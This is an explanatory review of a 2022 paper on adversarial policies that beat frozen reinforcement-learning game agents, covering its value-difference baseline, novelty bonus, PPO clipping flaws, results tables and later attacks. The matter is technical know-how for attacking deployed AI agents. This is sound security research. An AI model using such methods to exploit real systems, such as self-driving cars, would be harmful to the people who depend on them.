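# Curiosity-driven and victim-aware adversarial policies against two-player game agents

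## Attacking a game agent by playing against it

An adversarial policy is a game player trained to beat one particular AI opponent, using only legal moves that the opponent handles badly. *Curiosity-driven and victim-aware adversarial policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), presented at the computer security conference ACSAC, describes a new way to train such players. The method extends earlier attacks with a neural network that estimates how well the opponent is likely to do from any given state of the game, and a bonus for reaching states that look new in terms of that estimate.

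The victim is the agent under attack, and the attacker is the agent trained to beat it. A regular opponent, which has only learned to play the game well, serves as a comparison.

### Rewards, values and advantages

All these players are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step the game is in some state, which for a simulated robot includes the positions and speeds of its joints and the position of its opponent. The agent's policy gives a probability to every action it could take in that state. The agent draws an action from those probabilities, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which in many games is zero until somebody wins. Later rewards count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, once for every step of delay.

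The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its policy. Where only winning pays, a high value means that the agent is probably winning. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function had predicted:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Suppose the current state has a value of 400, the action earns no immediate reward, and the next state has a value of 600. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 600 − 400 = 194, so training should make that action more likely.

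Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind all the attacks on simulated robots described below, does this in small steps. It divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it leaves a narrow band around 1. If the band extends 0.2 on either side, a common setting, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further benefit in that update. PPO limits the change because the advantages come from games played under the old policy and are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently.

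### From two players to one

Early attacks on reinforcement learning agents mostly altered the agent's observations directly, for instance by adding faint noise to the image of a video game. To do that, an attacker must first break into the game engine. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) proposed a more realistic threat, in which the attacker controls another player in the same environment and can change the victim's observations only through that player's actions. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but can't edit the image it records.

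This attacker may play against the victim as often as it likes and watch its responses, but it cannot read the weights or internal activity of the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues also assume that the victim's policy is frozen. They argue that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

Freezing the victim also makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Against an opponent that is still learning, a move that works now may fail later. A frozen victim in a given state always draws its action from the same probabilities, so the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the attacker's move. The victim has become part of the environment, much like gravity or the friction of the floor. If T(s, a, v) gives the probabilities of the next state when the attacker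 plays a and the victim plays v, the attacker faces a one-player game with

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where v comes from the victim's fixed policy in state s.

The attacker can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on such a game, but it has to learn by playing. Even if it knew all the rules, it could not calculate T′, because the victim's policy is hidden.

### The first adversarial policies

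Gleave and colleagues took their victims from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, in which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built a set of contests between simulated robots and trained the players against each other (self-play). The contests run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, under 3% as many, and received one reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

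In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attacker plays the blocker. It never stands up, but lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without touching it. The attacker won 86% of games this way, against 47% for a regular opponent. In Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout, the attacking goalkeeper also stays on the ground. In Sumo-Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, attackers did less well, winning 62% and 45% of games, which was below the win rates of regular opponents.

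Gleave and colleagues tested whether any odd behaviour by an opponent is enough to beat the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won under 1% of games in You-Shall-Not-Pass and in Sumo, so the attacker has to find the particular strange behaviour that works. The evidence from Kick-And-Defend is weaker. The two untrained opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games there, presumably because a kicker can miss without any help from the goalkeeper.

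These robots were not strong players by human standards, but strong agents can be vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where it outplays any human. Most amateurs can beat these attackers. The attackers had more access to their victim than those of Gleave and colleagues, since they could run KataGo's network on any position they chose, though they could not read its weights. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them.

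### Why four-legged robots were harder to beat

The attack was weak in Sumo-Ants, the same wrestling match played by four-legged "Ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer of the victim's inputs. The victim observes the positions of its opponent's joints, which take 24 numbers to describe for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. With fewer numbers to vary, the attacker is less likely to find a combination that confuses the victim's network. Earlier research on image classifiers had similarly concluded that inputs with more dimensions make a classifier easier to fool.

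A single pair of games is a weak test of that explanation. An ant differs from a humanoid in more than its joint count, and four legs are harder to topple than two. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to isolating the cause. The attack at first found no adversarial policy in Simple Push, a small game of movement on a plane. They then let the players send each other one of 50 tokens, which enlarged the victim's observations without changing the game's dynamics, and the attack succeeded. It also succeeded without such a channel against some victims in Laser Tag, a grid game with far fewer dimensions than the robot contests. The number of inputs the attacker controls therefore seems to matter, but nobody has found a number below which a victim is safe.

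### When the game is not zero-sum

The attacker of Gleave and colleagues maximizes its own reward. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, this also minimizes the victim's reward. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, objected that most real games do not pay their players that way. Designers add intermediate rewards to help agents learn. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, agents earn points for killing enemies and collecting resources, and an attacker can pile up such points while barely troubling the victim. Even the robot contests are not strictly zero-sum under the rules that Guo and colleagues list. A draw in Sumo costs each player 1,000 points, the same as a loss. A blocker that stops the runner but falls over receives 0, while the runner still loses 1,000. (Gong and colleagues nevertheless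 class the robot games as zero-sum.)

The answer of Guo and colleagues, here called the value-difference attack, is to train the attacker to maximize

V(attacker) − V(victim),

its own expected reward minus the victim's. Because the victim is frozen, both terms change only when the attacker's policy changes, and the attacker can estimate both from its own observations. It needs one further piece of information, the victim's reward at each step. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic, since rewards follow from the result of the game and from statistics that players can see. That is easy to accept for wins and losses. It is less obvious for intermediate rewards, whose size is a private choice of whoever trained the victim. Their fallback is to train where the rewards are visible and then attack elsewhere, which works to a degree. Against an agent that it had not trained on, the attacker's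 non-loss rate (the share of games won or drawn) fell from 89% to 60% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, but only from 98% to 92% in StarCraft II.

In StarCraft II, the new attack won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the earlier one. The gains with humanoid robots were smaller, averaging 8.2 percentage points over six runs in Kick-And-Defend, 14.6 in Sumo-Humans and 24.1 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Sumo-Ants, neither attack won often. However, the game counts as a draw if a player leaves the arena without touching its opponent, and the value-difference attacker learned to jump off, avoiding defeat in about 88% of games. An attacker trained only on its own reward gains nothing by drawing instead of losing, because it loses 1,000 points either way. The value-difference attacker also counts its opponent's reward, and the difference between the two is 0 in a draw and −2,000 in a defeat.

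Lowering the victim's reward is not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues trained attackers on that goal alone, and in StarCraft II the attackers never won or drew a game. The two players start in different corners of a large map, and an attacker that earns nothing for building up its own forces has hardly any army when it reaches the victim. The goal is also a poor model of many real attackers. A car that pursued it would ram the victim without regard for its own safety. The more recent *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) keeps the aim of minimizing the victim's payoff but requires the attacker's policy to be a best response to some other policy, which rules out behaviour that would be self-defeating whatever policy the other player used.

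Guo and colleagues concede that their attack's advantage depends on the rewards. In a strictly zero-sum game, the victim's value is the negative of the attacker's, so subtracting the victim's value from the attacker's gives twice the attacker's value, and the two attacks are equivalent. They confirmed this in StarCraft II by removing the intermediate rewards, leaving only 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both attacks then won 98% of games.

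That experiment also suggests that an attacker free to choose its own training reward could have matched the new attack more simply, by training the earlier one on game results alone. The value-difference attack would still have been faster, since it levelled off after about 0.8 million training iterations with intermediate rewards and 1.6 million without them. According to Guo and colleagues, training on results alone is not an option in the robot games, because robots need intermediate rewards to learn to stand and run. Yet Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers on end-of-game rewards only, and in two of the games those attackers won without standing up.

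### The six games of the 2022 paper

Gong and colleagues used the value-difference attack as their baseline. They kept the five games that Guo and colleagues had used and added Run-To-Goal-Ants, a second game between the four-legged robots that had proved hard to attack.

| Game | Goal | Victim | Observation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | The kicker shoots a ball into a target area; the defender keeps it out | Kicker | 380–395 |
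| You-Shall-Not-Pass | The runner crosses a line; the blocker stops it | Runner | 380–395 |
| Sumo-Humans | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Either player | 380–395 |
| Sumo-Ants | The same, with four-legged robots | Either player | 137 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | Reach the finish line first | Either player | 122 |
| StarCraft II | Defeat the opponent's forces within a time limit | Either player | 857 |

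The sizes count every number an agent observes, including those describing its own body, so they are much larger than the 24 and 15 joint positions in the Sumo comparison.

For the robot games, Gong and colleagues chose among the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. Following the procedure of Guo and colleagues, they played each agent against the 2019 attackers, made the one with the highest win rate the victim, and kept the runner-up as the regular opponent. Run-To-Goal-Ants had only one agent to choose from. The StarCraft II victim came from Guo and colleagues, who had trained it by self-play until it won about 94% of its games against scripted bots. They used a small map designed for training because they lacked the computing power for a full-size one.

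## How the attack is trained

Training repeats the following loop for 20 million time steps in each robot game and 1.5 million in StarCraft II. The attacker uses its current policy to play a batch of games against the frozen victim. The training program records the attacker's observation, the attacker's action and both players' rewards at every step. It uses these records to compute a novelty bonus and three advantages. It then adjusts the attacker's policy to favour actions with high advantages and updates the networks used for these estimates.

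Six neural networks take part.

| Network | Output | How training changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's policy | Probability of each action | Maximizes the combined objective |
| Attacker's value network | Game reward the attacker can expect | Temporal-difference learning |
| Surrogate value network | Game reward the victim can expect | Temporal-difference learning |
| Intrinsic value network | Novelty bonus the attacker can expect | Temporal-difference learning |
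| Target network | Arbitrary numbers for each state | Never changes |
| Predictor network | A guess at the target network's output | Reduces the error of the guess |

The value-difference attack already trained a policy and a value network for each player, so the surrogate was not new in 2022. Gong and colleagues added the three networks that deal with novelty and connected them to the inside of the surrogate. The extra networks add training time, though Gong and colleagues give no running times. Guo and colleagues found that the value-difference attack took about 1.4 times as long to train as the 2019 attack, and the 2022 attack trains two more networks than the value-difference attack does.

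### Estimating the victim's prospects

The surrogate value network takes the attacker's observation as input and produces one number, an estimate of the victim's value function in that state. Temporal-difference learning fits it to the recorded games. The principle is that successive estimates should agree: the value of a state should equal the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The loss is the squared disagreement,

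[V(s) − (r + γV(s′))]²,

where V is the surrogate's estimate and r is the victim's reward. The estimates start out arbitrary. At the last step of a game there is no future left to guess, so the estimates for states near the end improve first, and the improvement then spreads back to earlier states.

An estimate of the victim's prospects is accurate only for the attacker's current policy. A runner's prospects from a given position are good against a blocker that can barely move, but worse once the blocker has found a weakness. The quantity the surrogate is fitted to therefore keeps changing until training ends.

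Some earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents used a different substitute for the victim, a network trained to imitate its actions. Gong and colleagues decided against this because their objective requires the victim's value, which a prediction of its next action does not provide.

### Rewarding new states

Gong and colleagues reasoned that an attacker that explores more widely should find more situations that the victim handles badly. They therefore added an intrinsic reward to the game's own rewards for reaching states that look new.

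*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which bases the agent's reward for novelty on a prediction error. A target network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of meaningless numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce this list for the states that the agent visits. Neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen few similar states. Counting visits and reducing the reward for each repeat could work in a game with few states, but not for a simulated robot, which almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles.

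Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and a second digit, always with the same total number of images. The more examples of the second digit a predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The test also showed that ordinary training did not teach predictors to copy the target network perfectly on inputs they had never seen. If it had, the bonus would vanish everywhere.

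The target network's output is meaningless, but it involves no chance and depends only on the current input, so the agent's prediction error can shrink with practice. Earlier methods instead had the agent predict its next observation and rewarded it for errors. Such an agent would be drawn to a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, an agent trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms.

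Gong and colleagues changed what goes into the two networks. Instead of the raw observation, both receive the output of the surrogate's penultimate layer, a list of 256 numbers. If x is this list, g the target network and h the predictor, the intrinsic reward is

e = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖².

The surrogate's last layer computes the victim's value from these 256 numbers, so they should contain the information relevant to that value and little else. This makes the attack "victim-aware". For example, if the angle of the attacker's left hand has no effect on who wins, two states that differ only in that angle should produce similar features, and the attacker will get little reward for moving that hand.

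### Combining the advantages

The attack computes an advantage from each value network with the usual formula, except that the intrinsic reward e replaces the game reward in the novelty calculation. The intrinsic value network lets the attacker get credit for an action that leads to new states several steps later. Burda and colleagues also estimated the two kinds of value separately, partly because the intrinsic reward for a given state changes during training while the game's rewards do not. In their tests, though, separate estimates did no better than a single one when both kinds of reward stopped at the end of each game.

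The attacker's combined advantage is its game advantage plus λ times its intrinsic advantage. The weight λ is 1.0 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and Run-To-Goal-Ants and 0.5 in the other four games. Gong and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. The value-difference attack similarly weights the victim's term. Guo and colleagues found that raising this weight from 1 to as much as 4 made little difference, and they left it at 1.

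Let A be the attacker's combined advantage, B the victim's advantage, and ρ PPO's ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Let clip(ρ) be the same ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is the clip range. Training then maximizes the average over all recorded steps of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − min(ρB, clip(ρ)B).

A single step with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that γ is 0.99, λ is 0.5 and neither player receives a game reward. The attacker's value rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the victim's falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The new state earns an intrinsic reward of 0.30, and the intrinsic value falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The advantages are:

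- attacker's game advantage: 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.0475
- victim's advantage: 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.104
- intrinsic advantage: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.195

The attacker's combined advantage is 0.0475 + 0.5 × 0.195 = 0.145. Before the policy changes, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the step contributes 0.145 − (−0.104) = 0.249 to the objective. Of this total, 0.0975 comes from novelty. The update makes the action more likely.

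The bonus does not depend on whether the new state is bad for the victim. If the victim's value had risen to 0.60 in this example, its advantage would have been 0.094. The step would then have counted against the action without the bonus, at 0.0475 − 0.094 = −0.0465, but in its favour with the bonus, at 0.051. Any method that rewards exploration will sometimes make this kind of mistake, but the exploration may lead to something better later.

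### New to the attacker or new to the victim

The intrinsic reward favors states that are new to the attacker, because the predictor trains only on the attacker's games. Gong and colleagues write that it leads the attacker to "novel states that the victim is not familiar with", but nothing in the formula depends on what the victim met during its own training. For example, a runner with hundreds of millions of steps of practice is used to seeing a blocker standing upright in its path. If the attacker has so far only fallen over, standing there is new to it and earns a large bonus. Conversely, once the attacker has spent thousands of games lying on the ground, that posture earns almost nothing, even though the frozen victim handles it no better than before.

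The algorithm better fits a more modest account, in which the bonus widens the attacker's search, and the game rewards and the victim's term determine which discoveries the attacker keeps. That is still a reason to expect better attacks. A predictor trained on the victim's games against regular opponents would come closer to measuring what is unfamiliar to the victim, but Gong and colleagues did not try one.

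Using the surrogate's features causes another problem because the surrogate is still training. In the original RND, an observation always produces the same input to both networks, so the error for a state tends to fall as the agent returns to it. Here, the same state may produce a different list of 256 numbers after the surrogate's next update. The predictor has not been trained on the new list, so its error can rise even though the attacker has not reached a new state. Some of this extra error may be useful, since the features probably change most where the surrogate's estimate of the victim's chances is changing. Gong and colleagues did not measure how much of the bonus comes from these changes in the features. At the start of training, the surrogate's weights are random, so its features carry no learned information about the victim.

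The scale of the features can also drift. Burda and colleagues call normalizing the inputs crucial because a frozen random network cannot adapt to their scale. They also rescale the bonus to keep its size steady. Gong and colleagues describe neither step. If the typical size of the bonus changes during training, a constant λ gives novelty more weight at some times than at others.

RND has weaknesses even with fixed inputs. According to *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), RND's bonuses are uneven across states early in training and also inconsistent after many updates to the predictor. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same inconsistency by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues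 (2023) avoided prediction errors in their own attack because a predictor can forget states it learned earlier, which then look new again. They instead measured novelty by the distance from a state to its near neighbours among recorded states.

Gong and colleagues argue that the intrinsic rewards cannot harm training because PPO guarantees that each policy update is small, but many small updates can still add up to a worse policy. Zheng and colleagues found that exploration bonuses can distract an attacker late in training when game rewards are sparse, and they added a mechanism that lowers the weight of the bonus. The 2022 attack keeps λ constant, so the influence of novelty shrinks only as much as the predictor's errors do.

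### A gap in the clipping

The claim that updates stay small is also doubtful for this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO with a deliberately pessimistic formula. It takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which ignores a large change in an action's probability when the change would improve the objective and counts it in full when it would make the objective worse. The paper compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with a clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or any other limit averaged −0.39.

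The 2022 objective subtracts such a minimum for the victim, which makes that term optimistic instead of pessimistic. In the worked example, if the clip range is 0.2 and the update has raised ρ to 1.3, the attacker's term stops growing at 1.2 × 0.145 = 0.174, as intended. For the victim's term, the minimum of 1.3 × (−0.104) and 1.2 × (−0.104) is −0.1352. Subtracting it adds 0.1352 to the objective, where a clipped term would add 0.1248. This contribution keeps growing with ρ, reaching 0.208 at a ratio of 2, so the objective always rewards making the action still more likely.

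Clipping also takes effect in the other direction, where it should not. If an update mistakenly makes this action less likely, so that ρ falls to 0.7, the victim's term stays at 0.8 × 0.104 = 0.0832 and no longer pushes the probability back up. The formula for PPO's gradient in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) confirms this. Outside the band, the gradient disappears only when the probability has moved in the direction that the advantage favours. Because the attacker wants the opposite of what favours the victim, subtracting the victim's term removes the gradient after a change that hurts the attacker, whereas PPO would remove it after a change that helps.

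In a strictly zero-sum game with no novelty bonus, B equals −A and the whole objective simplifies to

(ρ + clip(ρ))A.

Outside the band, the incentive is half as strong. The value-difference attack and the 2019 attack therefore have the same objective in such a game, but their updates are not exactly the same.

The formula comes from Guo and colleagues. They first derived an objective with a single difference, ρ(A − B), and a limit on how far the policy may move. They then replaced the limit with clipping, which they applied to each player's term separately. Clipping the difference as a whole would have kept PPO's safeguard. In the example, it would cap the objective at 1.2 × 0.249 = 0.2988, while the printed version reaches 0.3092 at a ratio of 1.3 and keeps rising as the ratio grows. Guo and colleagues also prove that their method steadily increases the gap between the players' values,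 but the proof is for an earlier form of the objective that explicitly penalizes large policy changes.

All this applies to the formula as printed, and a program can implement the clipping differently. The practical harm is probably limited, since the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch also restrict how far the policy moves. The gap also doesn't obviously favour either attack when Gong and colleagues compare theirs with the value-difference attack, because both use the same term for the victim.

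### Is it a black-box attack?

Gong and colleagues call their attack black-box, meaning the attacker has no access to the victim's internal parameters or training details. However, the attacker must know the victim's rewards to train the surrogate. The paper states this assumption, but the conference slides, which repeat the assumptions of the 2019 attack, omit it. Gong and colleagues consider the requirement compatible with a black-box attack because information about a game environment is usually public.

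Zheng and colleagues use a stricter definition, which excludes both the victim's value function and its training rewards. They argue that a developer needs these only during training and deploys the policy network alone, so someone who faces the finished agent can't see either. Training rewards can also include terms that an outsider would struggle to guess, such as small penalties for forceful movements. The only signal Zheng and colleagues allow the attacker is whether the victim succeeded at its task.

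They also object that the 2022 attack requires the victim's own value function, but this is mistaken because the surrogate replaces it. Their objection to using the victim's rewards does apply, though it matters more in some games than others. In the robot games, the victim's rewards that Guo and colleagues list depend only on the result, which any opponent can see. The objection matters more for the intermediate rewards in StarCraft II, but an attacker could satisfy the stricter definition by dropping those and training the surrogate on wins and losses alone. The surrogate would then estimate something close to the victim's chance of winning, though it might take longer to become accurate because it would have fewer rewards to learn from. Gong and colleagues did not test that version.

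## What the attack achieved in six games

Gong and colleagues trained the new attack and the value-difference attack against the same victims, using the network architectures, learning rate and discount factor from Guo and colleagues' code. Guo and colleagues had trained for 35 million steps in MuJoCo, but Gong and colleagues stopped both attacks at 20 million because win rates levelled off at about 15 million. The older code did not specify which version of StarCraft II it needed, so they chose one in which they could reproduce the published results.

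Luck plays a large part in reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained each attacker five times from different random seeds and averaged the results. Each evaluation consisted of 100 games. They also trained a victim-unaware variant, which feeds RND the raw observation instead of the surrogate's features. The table shows each attacker's win rate, in percent, at the point in training where its average over the five runs was highest.

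| Game | Value-difference attack | Victim-unaware variant | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo-Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Sumo-Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

### Where the average gain comes from

Gong and colleagues report that their attackers' win rates are 7.3 percentage points higher on average than those of the value-difference attack. Run-To-Goal-Ants accounts for 24 of the 44 points gained across the six games. The mean gain in the other five games is 4.0 points, and nearly all of it comes from Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

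In StarCraft II the older attack already won 96% of games, which left little room for improvement. The new attack reached that win rate in fewer steps, and it levelled off earlier in Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass. Gong and colleagues show this only as curves and don't say how many steps the new attack saved.

The paper attributes an average gain of 5.8 points to victim-awareness, the difference between the full method and the victim-unaware variant. That figure matches an average over the five MuJoCo games. The average gain is 4.8 points if StarCraft II is included, as it is in the 7.3-point figure. Run-To-Goal-Ants again accounts for most of the gain, 17 of the 29 total points.

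The ablation suggests that novelty measured on raw observations accounts for 15 of the 44 points and the surrogate's features for the other 29. But the comparison may be unfair to the victim-unaware variant because both versions used the same λ. RND's errors depend on the scale of its inputs, and raw observations can have a very different scale from the surrogate's 256 features, so the same λ could give novelty much more weight in one version than in the other. The victim-unaware variant might have done better with a different λ.

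The ablation also can't show whether the features help because they concern the victim. The attacker's own value network also condenses the observation to what matters for the attacker's rewards. When one player's win is the other's loss, this should be almost the same information as in the features about the victim. Gong and colleagues did not test RND with features from the attacker's own network. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from discarding irrelevant detail, and the novelty bonus would not need a model of the victim.

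### How much could be chance

If an attacker's true win rate is about 80%, its result over 100 games will typically be off by 4 points, and the difference between two such attackers by almost 6. Gains of 8 and 10 points would then be weak evidence of a real improvement. Averaging over five runs brings the total to 500 games per attack and cuts the typical error of the difference to about 2.5 points. However, playing more games doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which can be estimated only roughly from five runs. Gong and colleagues show this variation as a shaded band around each curve but give no figures for it and no significance test. Picking the highest point of each curve also overstates the performance of both attacks, especially the more erratic one.

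The jump from 3% to 27% in Run-To-Goal-Ants is much too large to be noise of this kind, but the smaller differences are less certain. In their experiments on defences, Gong and colleagues also measured how often the victims avoided losing to the best attackers. Subtracting those rates from 100 gives a second set of win rates for the attackers, which differs from the first by as much as 7 points. In Sumo-Ants, the new attack goes from 1 point behind the value-difference attack to 5 points ahead. In Sumo-Humans, it goes from 3 points ahead to 1 point behind. This is probably partly because the first set averages over five attackers and the second uses only the best one.

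The choice of λ is another reason for caution. The two games with a λ of 1.0, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Run-To-Goal-Ants, also have the largest gains. If Gong and colleagues tried both values in every game and kept the better result, the new attack had two chances to do well in each game, while the older one had only one. That could explain a few points of the average gain, but hardly the 24-point gain in Run-To-Goal-Ants.

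### Does it beat ordinary play?

Gong and colleagues say their attack is the first to work in MuJoCo's low-dimensional two-player games, which are played between four-legged robots. It does better than the value-difference attack in Run-To-Goal-Ants. But an attack is most interesting if it beats the victim more often than a regular opponent does, since any competent player will win some games. The victims' non-loss rates allow this comparison, and the table shows how many games out of 100 the victim lost to each opponent.

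| Game | New attack | Value-difference attack | Regular opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | 84 | 77 | 52 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 82 | 72 | 45 |
| Sumo-Humans | 42 | 43 | 33 |
| StarCraft II | 97 | 98 | 32 |
| Sumo-Ants | 11 | 6 | 45 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 30 | 3 | 42 |

In StarCraft II and the three humanoid games, the new attack beats the victim 9 to 65 percentage points more often than a regular opponent does. In both ant games, it wins less often than the regular opponent, which in Run-To-Goal-Ants is a copy of the victim because no other agent was available.

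The pattern in Sumo-Ants also appears in separate experiments by Bui, Mai and Nguyen (*Imitating Opponent to Win*, 2023), who played 1,000 games with each opponent. A regular opponent won 39% of its games, while none of the four attacks they tested won more than 10%. These attackers mostly play for a draw by leaving the arena. Gong and colleagues' attackers avoided defeat in 83% of games, the same rate as attackers trained with the value-difference attack.

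The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attackers, which had far less training. According to Bui and colleagues, the regular agents trained for around a billion steps, 50 times as many as the new attack used. Winning 27% to 30% of races after 20 million steps is a real improvement in learning speed, but the attacker may simply have learned to run reasonably well. Gong and colleagues do not describe how it wins. Some of the new wins also replaced draws rather than losses, since the attacker's win rate rose by 24 points while its non-loss rate rose by only 16, from 22% to 38%.

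### Strange postures

The new attackers' behaviour is easier to interpret in two humanoid games, Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass. They lie on the ground in odd positions and never stand up, and the victim fails to kick the ball properly in the first game or to cross the line in the second. Regular opponents run, push and block.

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues had already trained attackers that won by lying on the ground. The published snapshots don't show that curiosity led to a different kind of trick, so the extra 8 and 10 points may come from a more effective version of the same one.

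Bui and colleagues tested whether such an attacker needs to react to its victim by replacing everything it could see of the victim with zeros. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a regular blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, since it has to see the runner to stop it. The value-difference attacker's win rate fell only from 68% to 65%. But in Sumo-Humans its win rate fell from 36% to 1%, so it did depend on seeing its opponent in that game. Nobody has reported the same test for the 2022 attackers.

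### What the plots of victim actions show

Gong and colleagues also argue that their attack finds additional vulnerabilities. As evidence, they plot the victim's actions against the new attacker, the value-difference attacker and a regular opponent. The plots use t-SNE, which arranges data with many dimensions on a flat surface so that similar items are near each other. In Run-To-Goal-Ants, the victim's actions cover a larger area against the new attacker than against the value-difference attacker, and both sets of actions differ from those against a regular opponent.

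This is weak evidence, partly because t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together but does not preserve distances or densities across the whole plot. A cloud of points that covers twice the area does not necessarily contain actions that are twice as varied.

More importantly, an unusual action isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good player responds differently to different opponents. An attacker with a novelty bonus creates more varied situations, so the victim would act in more varied ways even if it handled all of them well. The problem is worse in Run-To-Goal-Ants, the main example. The value-difference attacker won only 3% of games there, so the victim may have just run to the finish line most of the time.

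The plots also do not mark which actions came from games the victim lost. A more direct test would be to retrain the victim until it reliably beats the value-difference attackers, then check whether the new attackers still win. If they did, they would have to be using a weakness that the older attack missed.

### Later attacks in the same games

Researchers have since tried several other ways to strengthen adversarial policies. Bui and colleagues train an imitator, a network that learns to reproduce the victim's actions from recorded games. The attacker receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to hinder the attacker, so the attacker prepares for a somewhat tougher opponent than the real one. The two approaches are compatible, although Gong and colleagues had rejected imitation. Bui and colleagues also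 show that an attacker can pursue the aim of the value-difference attack by training on its own reward minus the victim's at each step, without separately estimating the victim's value.

Imitation helped most in Sumo-Humans, where the enhanced attacker won 72% of games, compared with 36% for the value-difference attacker. The 2022 attack had gained only 3 points in that game. Imitation did not improve results in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

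Zheng and colleagues stay closer to the idea of curiosity. They designed four exploration bonuses, none of which needs a surrogate:

- State coverage rewards the attacker for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states.
- Policy coverage rewards states that have been rare over the whole of training.
- Risk rewards drawing the victim towards a state that is bad for it, by default its starting position.
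- Divergence rewards the attacker for behaving differently from its own earlier policies.

An attacker trained with policy coverage and an automatically adjusted weight won 83.91% of games in You-Shall-Not-Pass, compared with 59.64% for the 2019 attack. The new attacker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground.

One test supports the reasoning behind victim-awareness. The policy-coverage bonus has separate terms for new attacker states and new victim states. When only the attacker's states counted, the win rate fell to about 60%, no better than without a bonus. In this game, novelty seems to help when it involves the victim, and the attacker could measure that novelty directly from the victim's position and movements.

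*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design the attacker's reward. In each round, GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, the program briefly trains an attacker on each, and GPT-4o uses the results to write better ones. After four rounds, the attacker trains on the best-performing reward, then practises on states where a random action by the victim would most reduce the victim's chances.

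The next table shows attackers' win rates in percent. The first number in each cell is for the older attack, as the same researchers measured it, and the second is for their own attack.

| Source | Older attack | Kick-And-Defend | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Sumo-Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Value-difference | 76 → 84 | 66 → 76 | 43 → 46 |
| Bui and colleagues, enhanced version | Value-difference | 80 → 89 | 68 → 67 | 36 → 72 |
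| Jiang and colleagues | Value-difference | 80 → 91 | 74 → 85 | 51 → 65 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2019 attack | 47 → 57 | 60 → 84 | Not tested |

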